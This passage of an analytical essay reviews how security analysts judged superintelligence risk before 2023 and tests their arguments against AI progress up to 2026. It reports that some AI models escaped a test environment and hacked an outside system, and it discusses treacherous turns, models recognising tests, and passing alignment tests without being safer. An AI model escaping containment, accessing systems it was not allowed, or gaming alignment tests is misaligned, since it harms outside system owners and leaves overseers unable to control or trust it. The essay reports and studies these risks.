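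### The case against it

The surveys that suggested human-level AI was decades away also reported a non-negligible risk of catastrophe. An analyst who cited the 2016 survey for its long timeline could have read in the same paper that respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within nine years and a median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction.

Defence planners don't normally ignore a danger just because it is unlikely. In 2015 the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, a think tank, published a poll of 50 national-security experts about possible wars. Their median estimate of the chance of nuclear war between NATO and Russia in the next twenty years was about 5%. The United States still planned for one, and in 2017 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that American nuclear forces would cost $1.2 trillion over the next thirty years.

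Watching for warning signs would have taken almost no effort by comparison. In the passages of the White House report that MIRI reproduced, the council recommended repeating expert surveys often enough to measure changes in opinion, and also suggested prediction markets. The 2016 survey took each respondent about 12 minutes, and a large think tank could have run one like it every year.

Analysts had options other than dismissing the risk. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported that most of its field doubted superintelligence, but it still told the White House that research on safer AI was urgent. It also suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions where people could no longer oversee them. Bostrom's institute listed "interruptibility" among its research topics, meaning ways to keep a learning system from benefiting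 when it resists human interference. A think tank couldn't have solved that problem, but it could have advised the Pentagon to fund research on it.

Whether analysts should have covered superintelligence depends on what they were asked to do. A RAND team answering an Air Force question about ethics had no duty to cover it, but think tanks also sell long-range forecasts. The National Intelligence Council, which produces a long-range outlook for the US government every four years, thanked CNAS, CSIS, Brookings and RAND for research and commissioned assessments that went into its 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*. That edition lists "runaway AI" beside engineered pandemics and nuclear war as a possible existential threat. Vu (2021), a former associate director of the Office of Naval Research's international arm, repeated the list that April in a commentary for a Singapore think tank and recommended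 working out strategies in advance. By then an analyst could mention the subject briefly without looking eccentric.

### A rough calculation

An analyst in 2018 could have compared the danger with a more familiar one by multiplying two numbers from the 2016 survey:

$$0.10 \times 0.05 = 0.005$$

This is a 0.5% chance that human-level AI would arrive within nine years and eventually turn out extremely badly. Spread evenly over the nine years, it comes to about 0.06% a year. The figure dates the arrival of the machine, and the catastrophe itself might come much later. Other surveys give other answers:

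| Source of the figures | Years to a 10% chance of human-level AI | Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Product | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues when asked about occupations, with the outcome figure from Horowitz | 20 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Grace and colleagues, main question | 9 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| Müller and Bostrom, most-cited authors | 11 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Müller and Bostrom, everyone | 10 | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |

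The 2% in the first row comes from the 2019 survey, which nobody outside the project could read until 2022. An analyst in 2018 could have worked out the other three rows.

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019) collected the published estimates of the risk of nuclear war and converted them to annual rates. One estimate came from *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), which modelled how a false alarm might lead to a real launch.

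| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Any nuclear war (combined estimate) | 1.1% |
| US-Russian nuclear war through a false alarm (Barrett and colleagues) | 0.9% |
| US-Russian nuclear war from any cause (combined estimate) | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war that kills at least a billion people (2008 Oxford survey) | 0.12% |
| Human extinction through nuclear war (2008 Oxford survey) | 0.011% |
| US-Russian nuclear war (professional forecasters, 2018) | 0.01% |

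The middle estimate for AI, 0.06% a year, is about a seventh of the combined estimate for a US-Russian nuclear war and half the estimate for a nuclear war that kills a billion people. It is about five times the estimate for extinction through nuclear war, which even the lowest AI estimate roughly equals. The Oxford respondents were the same conference-goers Sullivan cited, so their figures need particular caution.

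Planners also weigh how much harm an event would do. If "extremely bad" means that everyone dies, a 0.5% chance with 7.4 billion people alive means 37 million expected deaths, or about four million a year over the nine years. A 0.12% annual chance of a war that kills a billion people means 1.2 million expected deaths a year. By this measure, planners had reason to consider the danger from AI alongside nuclear war, though not necessarily to rank it higher.

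A later forecasting tournament allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people judged both dangers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including "superforecasters" with a record of accurate short-range predictions, about catastrophes up to 2100. According to Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, the median superforecaster gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and AI about 2%. The median superforecaster also thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, at 0.38% against 0.074%. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 between these and other risks, both the superforecasters and the experts gave the largest share to AI. The institute published the results in 2023, too late for the analysts to use, but they suggest that the rough calculation was not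 wildly wrong.

### Objections to the calculation

The survey forecasts are weak evidence. They depend on how the question is worded, and they can change quickly. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) reported that the date by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving had moved 13 years earlier in the year since the previous survey. A third of the 2016 respondents also said they had thought only a little, or very little, about when human-level AI would arrive.

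Estimates of small probabilities are especially sensitive to how the question is worded. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's estimates of extinction risk fell about a million-fold when it asked for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, a finding discussed in comments on its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A similar shift would turn the researchers' 5% into one in 20 million. Researchers are probably less suggestible than the public on this subject, but nobody had tested how much less.

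The nuclear estimates were also uncertain. Barrett and colleagues built theirs from a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the path to disaster into steps, and treated false alarms as random events occurring at an average rate. No false alarm had ever started a nuclear war, so they relied on near misses. Their 90% range for the annual risk was 0.02% to 7%, a factor of 350. RAND found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing this risk. Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* (2022) reports that President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser thought they were one in 100.

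The Brookings article then rejects such numbers altogether and recommends identifying the paths that could lead to nuclear war and making each less attractive. An analyst who agreed could have rejected both tables and still asked which paths might lead to people losing control of an advanced AI. Security analysts had worked for decades on nuclear war, a vast danger whose probability nobody could measure, so unreliable estimates were a poor reason not to study the danger from AI.

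Another objection is that the two inputs are not independent. The survey asked how human-level AI would turn out whenever it came, and most respondents expected it decades later. If it came within nine years, people would have had less time to learn to control it, so the chance of disaster would presumably be higher than 5%. A 10% chance would double the product to 1%.

Multiplying averages from many people can also give a different result from averaging each person's own estimate. Suppose half the researchers see a 20% chance of early arrival and the rest see none, which averages 10%. If the first half put the chance of disaster at 2% and the second half at 8%, the average is 5%, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.5%. But only the first half think early disaster is possible, and they put it at 0.4%, so the average across everyone is 0.2%. If the two halves swap their views on disaster,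 that average is 0.8%. Readers can't tell from the published summaries which case is closer to the truth.

The most serious objection is that multiplying a small probability by a vast harm can justify almost anything. A $2 million government office that lowered the 0.5% probability by one part in 100,000 would save 370 lives in expectation, at about $5,400 each, which is very cheap. But nobody could tell whether the office had that effect, no effect, or the opposite one, so the same arithmetic would also support an office with the opposite policy.

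This is a good reason not to choose policies by this calculation, especially expensive ones. It is a weaker reason to ignore the subject. The danger in the survey was one in 200, not one in a billion, over a period no longer than many weapons programmes. Nuclear planners accept probabilities of that size as grounds for thinking ahead, then judge each proposal by its cost and whether it would plausibly work. By that standard, a regular survey and some safety research were easy to defend in 2018, but a halt to AI research was not.

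### Judging each kind of dismissal

Confident rebuttals were unreasonable throughout the period. Geist's claim of "practical impossibility" went well beyond his evidence, and JASON's remark that the fears seemed "at best uninformed" was a poor guide to what researchers thought. But Geist at least engaged with Bostrom's argument, and the 2016 survey would have supported him if he had claimed only that a sudden leap to superintelligence was unlikely. His claim of impossibility would have been harder still to defend after 2020, because he had argued that reasoning slows down as knowledge grows, and GPT-3 was trained on far more text than its predecessors and was better at most tasks. Doubts about the pace of progress remained defensible. Lohn and Musser's 2022 argument that rising costs would slow AI is a good example, because readers could check its assumptions.

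Before 2020, it was mostly reasonable to forecast that superintelligence was "probably decades" away, since that was the middle of expert opinion. The common fault was to leave out the early end of the range of estimates, as the Congressional Research Service did. The advice to wait was weaker, because waiting made sense only if someone was monitoring AI progress, and apart from the White House council, few of those who recommended waiting said who should do the monitoring.

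After 2020, "decades away" was still a defensible central guess, and the 2022 AI Impacts survey supported it. But it had become careless to repeat the phrase without a source or a range, as the National Security Commission did in 2021. Forecasts for particular abilities were also changing faster than the headline date. In 2016 researchers expected a machine to write a best-selling novel by 2059, but the 2019 survey that Horowitz helped to run put the date at 2034. The 2025 Brookings article is a more careful example of treating the risk as distant, because it gives reasons for expecting slow progress and also calls it extremely risky to develop general AI before making some progress on alignment.

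Omission is the hardest form of dismissal to judge, because a single report can leave out superintelligence for a good reason. Reports on targeting, procurement or the ethics of a particular weapon were right to stick to their subject, both before and after 2020. But if fifty authors each leave a subject to somebody else, the government gets no advice on it, even though each author may have acted sensibly. The people who set research agendas are more responsible for that than the authors are. Before 2020, it was understandable for the head of a large think tank to assign nobody to general AI, though probably a mistake given how little a part-time researcher would have cost. By 2021, that choice was hard to defend.

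The commission's failure to discuss extinction is the least excusable omission, because its mandate allowed it to cover the subject and three organisations had warned it in writing about general AI.

### Hindsight

Anyone who makes these judgements in late 2026 knows how quickly AI improved, and that makes the early warnings look more obvious than they were. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. People who had heard an ending generally rated it as more likely from the start than people who had heard none. Telling them to ignore what they knew didn't help much.

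One precaution against hindsight is to use only evidence that was public at the time, so the date of the 2% figure matters. Another is to imagine the opposite outcome. If language models had stopped improving in 2021, the commission's forecast would now look shrewd, but it would still have had no source, so criticizing the lack of a source doesn't depend on what happened next. Calling the commission foolish for doubting that general AI could arrive in the 2020s would rely on hindsight, because most experts doubted it too.

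A 10% forecast can be reasonable whether or not the event happens. In 2005 Senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which the median expert saw a 10% chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within five years, and 20% within ten. No attack occurred in either period. That doesn't discredit the experts, since they had thought an attack unlikely. Similarly, human-level AI by 2025 would not have refuted researchers who had given it a 10% chance, and the absence of an AI catastrophe so far doesn't prove that the worry was silly.

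Later events have not settled whose judgement to trust on such questions either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's 2022 questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been about eight times the superforecasters'.

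### What a reasonable analyst might have written

A paragraph would have been enough in 2018. This one is invented, but every fact in it was available:

> This study covers AI that armed forces could use within ten years. It leaves out general AI, which most researchers expect to take decades, though they disagree widely. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run result would be as bad as human extinction. We don't know how far to trust these figures. The Defense Department should repeat the survey every two years and name an official to act on the results.

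The author of such a paragraph wouldn't have had to believe Bostrom, and could have spent the rest of the study on drones.

By 2021, GPT-3 and the scaling experiments had appeared, and Cotra had published a forecast with explicit assumptions. Joe Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had also broken the danger into steps, much as a fault tree does, so a reader who thought one step too likely could change its estimate. Hadshar lists his first four estimates. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that AI capable of planning and acting strategically would be feasible by 2070, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build it. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but superficially attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would then seek power in very damaging ways. The product of these is about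 14%. His further steps reduced the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 to about 5%, or about 0.1% a year, which is close to the middle of the survey figures.

An analyst in 2021 might therefore have written something like this:

> General AI may still be decades away, but we are less sure of that than we were in 2018. Language models have kept improving as they have grown larger, and they now do many tasks nobody trained them to do. One detailed forecast gives AI that could transform society a better than 10% chance by 2036, well within the service life of equipment now on order. Planners should study at least one case in which such a system arrives early and its developers can't reliably control it. They should decide beforehand which test results would justify a delay, and raise the subject in talks with China.

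In September 2021, six months after the commission reported to Congress, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* stated that ministers took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. It assigned the Office for AI, a small unit in Whitehall, to coordinate work across departments to assess that risk.

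## 2023 to 2026: how the pre-2023 arguments held up

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next four years AI improved fast enough to test much of what security analysts had written about it. Five arguments had come up repeatedly in their work: machines would hit diminishing returns, narrow AI would not lead to general AI, general AI was decades away, there would be ample warning, and worry about superintelligence distracted people from real military AI. Neither these arguments nor the rapid progress settles whether a superintelligence would cause human extinction. An analyst who misjudged how quickly AI would improve could still have been right that people would keep control of it.

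### Diminishing returns

Geist argued in 2015 that a machine's improvement would stall because reasoning slows down as knowledge grows, but so far it hasn't. METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

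The trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, turning 27 hours into about 12 or 62. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI, so models passed through that range unusually easily. That exaggerates the early part of the trend but not the recent part.

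A more damaging objection is that benchmarks are easier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could handle at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at METR's pace, AI's performance on real research work would trail the benchmark by about 18 months. The lag would be longer if real work improves more slowly, as Naam thinks. Either way, progress continues, but more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

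But continued progress doesn't refute diminishing returns, because companies also kept putting more money and computing power into AI. In Bostrom's ratio, ability $I$ rises at a rate equal to effort divided by recalcitrance. Suppose that effort grows exponentially, as $e^{gt}$, while recalcitrance grows as $I^k$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c\,e^{gt}}{I^{k}}, \qquad \text{so in the long run} \qquad I \propto e^{gt/(k+1)}$$

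Ability then keeps growing exponentially, but more slowly than effort. With $k = 2$, ability doubles every 18 months if effort doubles every six months. Even if recalcitrance rises exponentially with ability, which is closer to Geist's view, ability still grows linearly. So he may have been wrong about what would follow even if each improvement is harder than the last, as he argued.

If spending stops growing, as Lohn and Musser expected it eventually would, progress should slow sharply unless AI does much of the research itself. METR investigated AI's contribution to research at Anthropic in October 2026 and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Outsiders can't check this finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic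 in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Whether AI can drive an intelligence explosion is therefore still an open question.

Geist's point about experiments has held up better. He had mocked a scenario in which a superintelligence starts by working out how proteins fold, and AlphaFold 2 largely solved that problem without being superintelligent. But it could do so without new experiments only because it drew on the results of decades of laboratory work. Progress since then has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer without a laboratory. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found a clear speed-up from 2024 but warned that it might not extend to work that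 is harder to check.

### From narrow AI to general AI

Larry Lewis of CNA had contrasted steady improvements in AI with general AI, a revolution that had repeatedly failed to arrive. The AI systems of 2026 came largely from such improvements. Developers made language models like GPT-3 larger, trained them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and let them use computers. The resulting systems were much more general than anything the analysts had classed as narrow AI in 2018.

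The Remote Labor Index measures this breadth with real freelance work. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*). The projects range from architecture and graphic design to audio, data analysis and web applications. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*).

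When *Remote Labor Index*, the paper introducing the test, came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Chinese news site DoNews (2026) reported a record of 16.1% in July 2026, up from 4.17%. In November, the record rose to 41.3% with the launch of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The record doubled four times in about a year, but it can double only once more because scores can't exceed 100%.

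The distinction between narrow and general AI still has some use. Claude Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional on most of the projects. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which depends on judgement, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI does not yet match people across the full range of cognitive tasks. But the claim that narrow AI "does not lead to" general AI looks much weaker than it did, because the remaining gaps are in particular kinds of work and many have been closing quickly.

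### "Decades away"

An analyst who wrote in 2018 that general AI was decades away could still be proved right, but not before about 2038. The shorter-range forecasts behind such statements are easier to check, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred.

The best-documented set of pre-2023 arguments comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity in four stages over four months. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT appeared. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so both groups had a reason to explain their reasoning and to listen.

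Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% among the experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. It also says the structured debate barely brought the two groups closer together.

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Four of them concerned AI's performance in tests, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

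| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four results are. If they were fully independent, the experts gave the combined outcome about 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, and if they are counted as one surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of only about 2.5.

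Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green technology. For example, they greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, and a think tank with no AI specialists could have run such a program in 2018.

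The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about extinction. So the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks doesn't by itself show that their 0.38% estimate is too low. A forecaster whose low figure depended on slow progress should probably raise it, but one who expected people to keep control of even very capable machines has less reason to.

The writer Benjamin Todd found the same bias in more recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics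 problems, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September.

The largest error concerned original mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%. By October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

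Not all the forecasts Todd reports were too slow. Most people expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Todd's own prediction of AI companies' revenue may also turn out too high. Analysts who doubted that AI would soon transform the economy have therefore been more accurate than those who doubted that its capabilities would advance quickly.

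Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report tried to estimate when transformative AI would arrive, also checked her forecasts in public. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon of any model was about five hours, she predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts "much too conservative". METR reported a figure of 27 hours in November, which suggests that her January forecast was quite good, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

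### Ample warning

Obama had expected people to see general AI coming and figure out what to do about it, and there have been warnings. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into an outside system. Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan of CNAS called this a "warning shot" and the first publicly known incident of its kind.

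In September, METR's president testified about the incident at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents. It is much better to have such warnings than to face Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a dangerous system gives no sign of trouble until it is too late.

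It is more doubtful that the warning was ample. Forecasts gave little notice of the mathematical results, and the tests are becoming less informative as models improve. When Cotra revisited her prediction in March, the 95% confidence interval for the newest model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. An official who wanted to act when models reached a 40-hour time horizon could not have told whether they already had.

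People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which limits how much it helps to agree on thresholds in advance. Anthropic had an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed it, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. METR published this in November, almost four months later, which is long enough for another doubling at the current pace. The White House council's 2016 plan to watch for milestones had the same weakness.

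### A distraction from military AI?

Geist's complaint that superintelligence distracts from nearer dangers isn't a forecast, so it can't be tested against a benchmark. But security institutes have since studied both subjects, and the clearest example counts against him. The essays on a race to general AI by Kreps and colleagues came partly from RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative, which is funded by gifts and RAND's own income, not by the Pentagon, so there is no sign that it took money from military research.

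The essays also deal with the danger Geist cared about most, that AI could undermine nuclear stability. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argued that even general AI would not let a country safely destroy a rival's nuclear forces, because the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from networks. He added that the attacker could never test the whole plan. Karl Mueller of RAND answered that leaders might attack because they believed a rival was about to gain such an ability, even if it was impossible. Geist and Lohn had made nearly the same point about missile-tracking AI in 2018.

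Some analysts still think AGI gets too much attention. CNAS's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025) praised the White House for leaving the term out of its AI Action Plan. It argued that AGI has no clear definition and that alarming predictions bring AI companies more users and revenue. The complaint about the definition is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had to define the arrival of AGI by whether Nick Bostrom says it exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and experts gave it 9%. But a government can stop using the term and still track what models can do. CNAS's article on the July incident took this approach and warned Washington not to ignore the incident.

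### Security analysts after 2022

The bluntest dismissal came after ChatGPT's release. In 2023 CSIS published *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, in which James Lewis, who ran its technology programme, called the idea of an existential threat from AI "nonsense with no basis in fact". He compared it to failed predictions of famine, overpopulation and a pandemic that would kill tens of millions. He attributed the idea's appeal to memories of the nuclear arms race, a loss of faith in democratic government and competition for attention online.

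Past false alarms are a reason to start out sceptical. But Lewis didn't discuss whether a capable machine might pursue a badly specified goal, so he explained why people might believe the extinction argument without showing what was wrong with it. His examples also support his case less than they seem to. He put the COVID-19 death toll at 7 million, roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pandemic forecast was not far off. And he accepted that nuclear weapons had posed a real existential threat, so he could not rule out such threats in general.

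Miles Brundage, who had defended Bostrom's book in 2015, became more worried. In his essay for the Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps and colleagues, he expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and warned that competition was already leading companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps thought a faster and more open race might be safer, because the most dangerous time would be a long period of uncertainty before general AI, when governments could misjudge one another. Her argument concerns war between states. If the main danger is losing control of AI, a faster race leaves less time to prevent it.

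Michael Horowitz, who had left superintelligence out of his 2018 article, co-edited the collection. That was consistent with his earlier position, since he had never claimed to know when such a machine would arrive. Eric Schmidt's position changed more. In 2021, the commission he chaired said breakthroughs in general AI were decades away, but Todd recalls that by July 2025 Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's success in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

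### What nobody can score yet

AI has not caused a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, but this is almost no evidence of who was right, because both the experts and the superforecasters in the tournament expected the first four years to be safe. If their risk estimates are spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the chance of four safe years was about 99.8% on the experts' estimate of 3% and about 99.98% on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

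Better evidence has to come from the AI systems themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues for calm through separate claims that a critic can examine. Among them are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely misaligned in general without anyone knowing. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong. Abilities might change suddenly as models grow, and models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The second possibility is a condition for a treacherous turn.

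In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

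This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about later ones. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so safety that depends on the models' limited ability may not last long. Sceptics can reply that alignment methods will also improve, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work leaves more time than METR's trend suggests.

The July escape also supports both sides. Models broke out of a test environment and into other people's systems, which is evidence that developers don't fully control them. But the escape was discovered before the models did anything catastrophic, which is evidence that people can still catch such behaviour. A more capable model might be harder to catch, and Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish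 results from alignment tests, but she noted that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.
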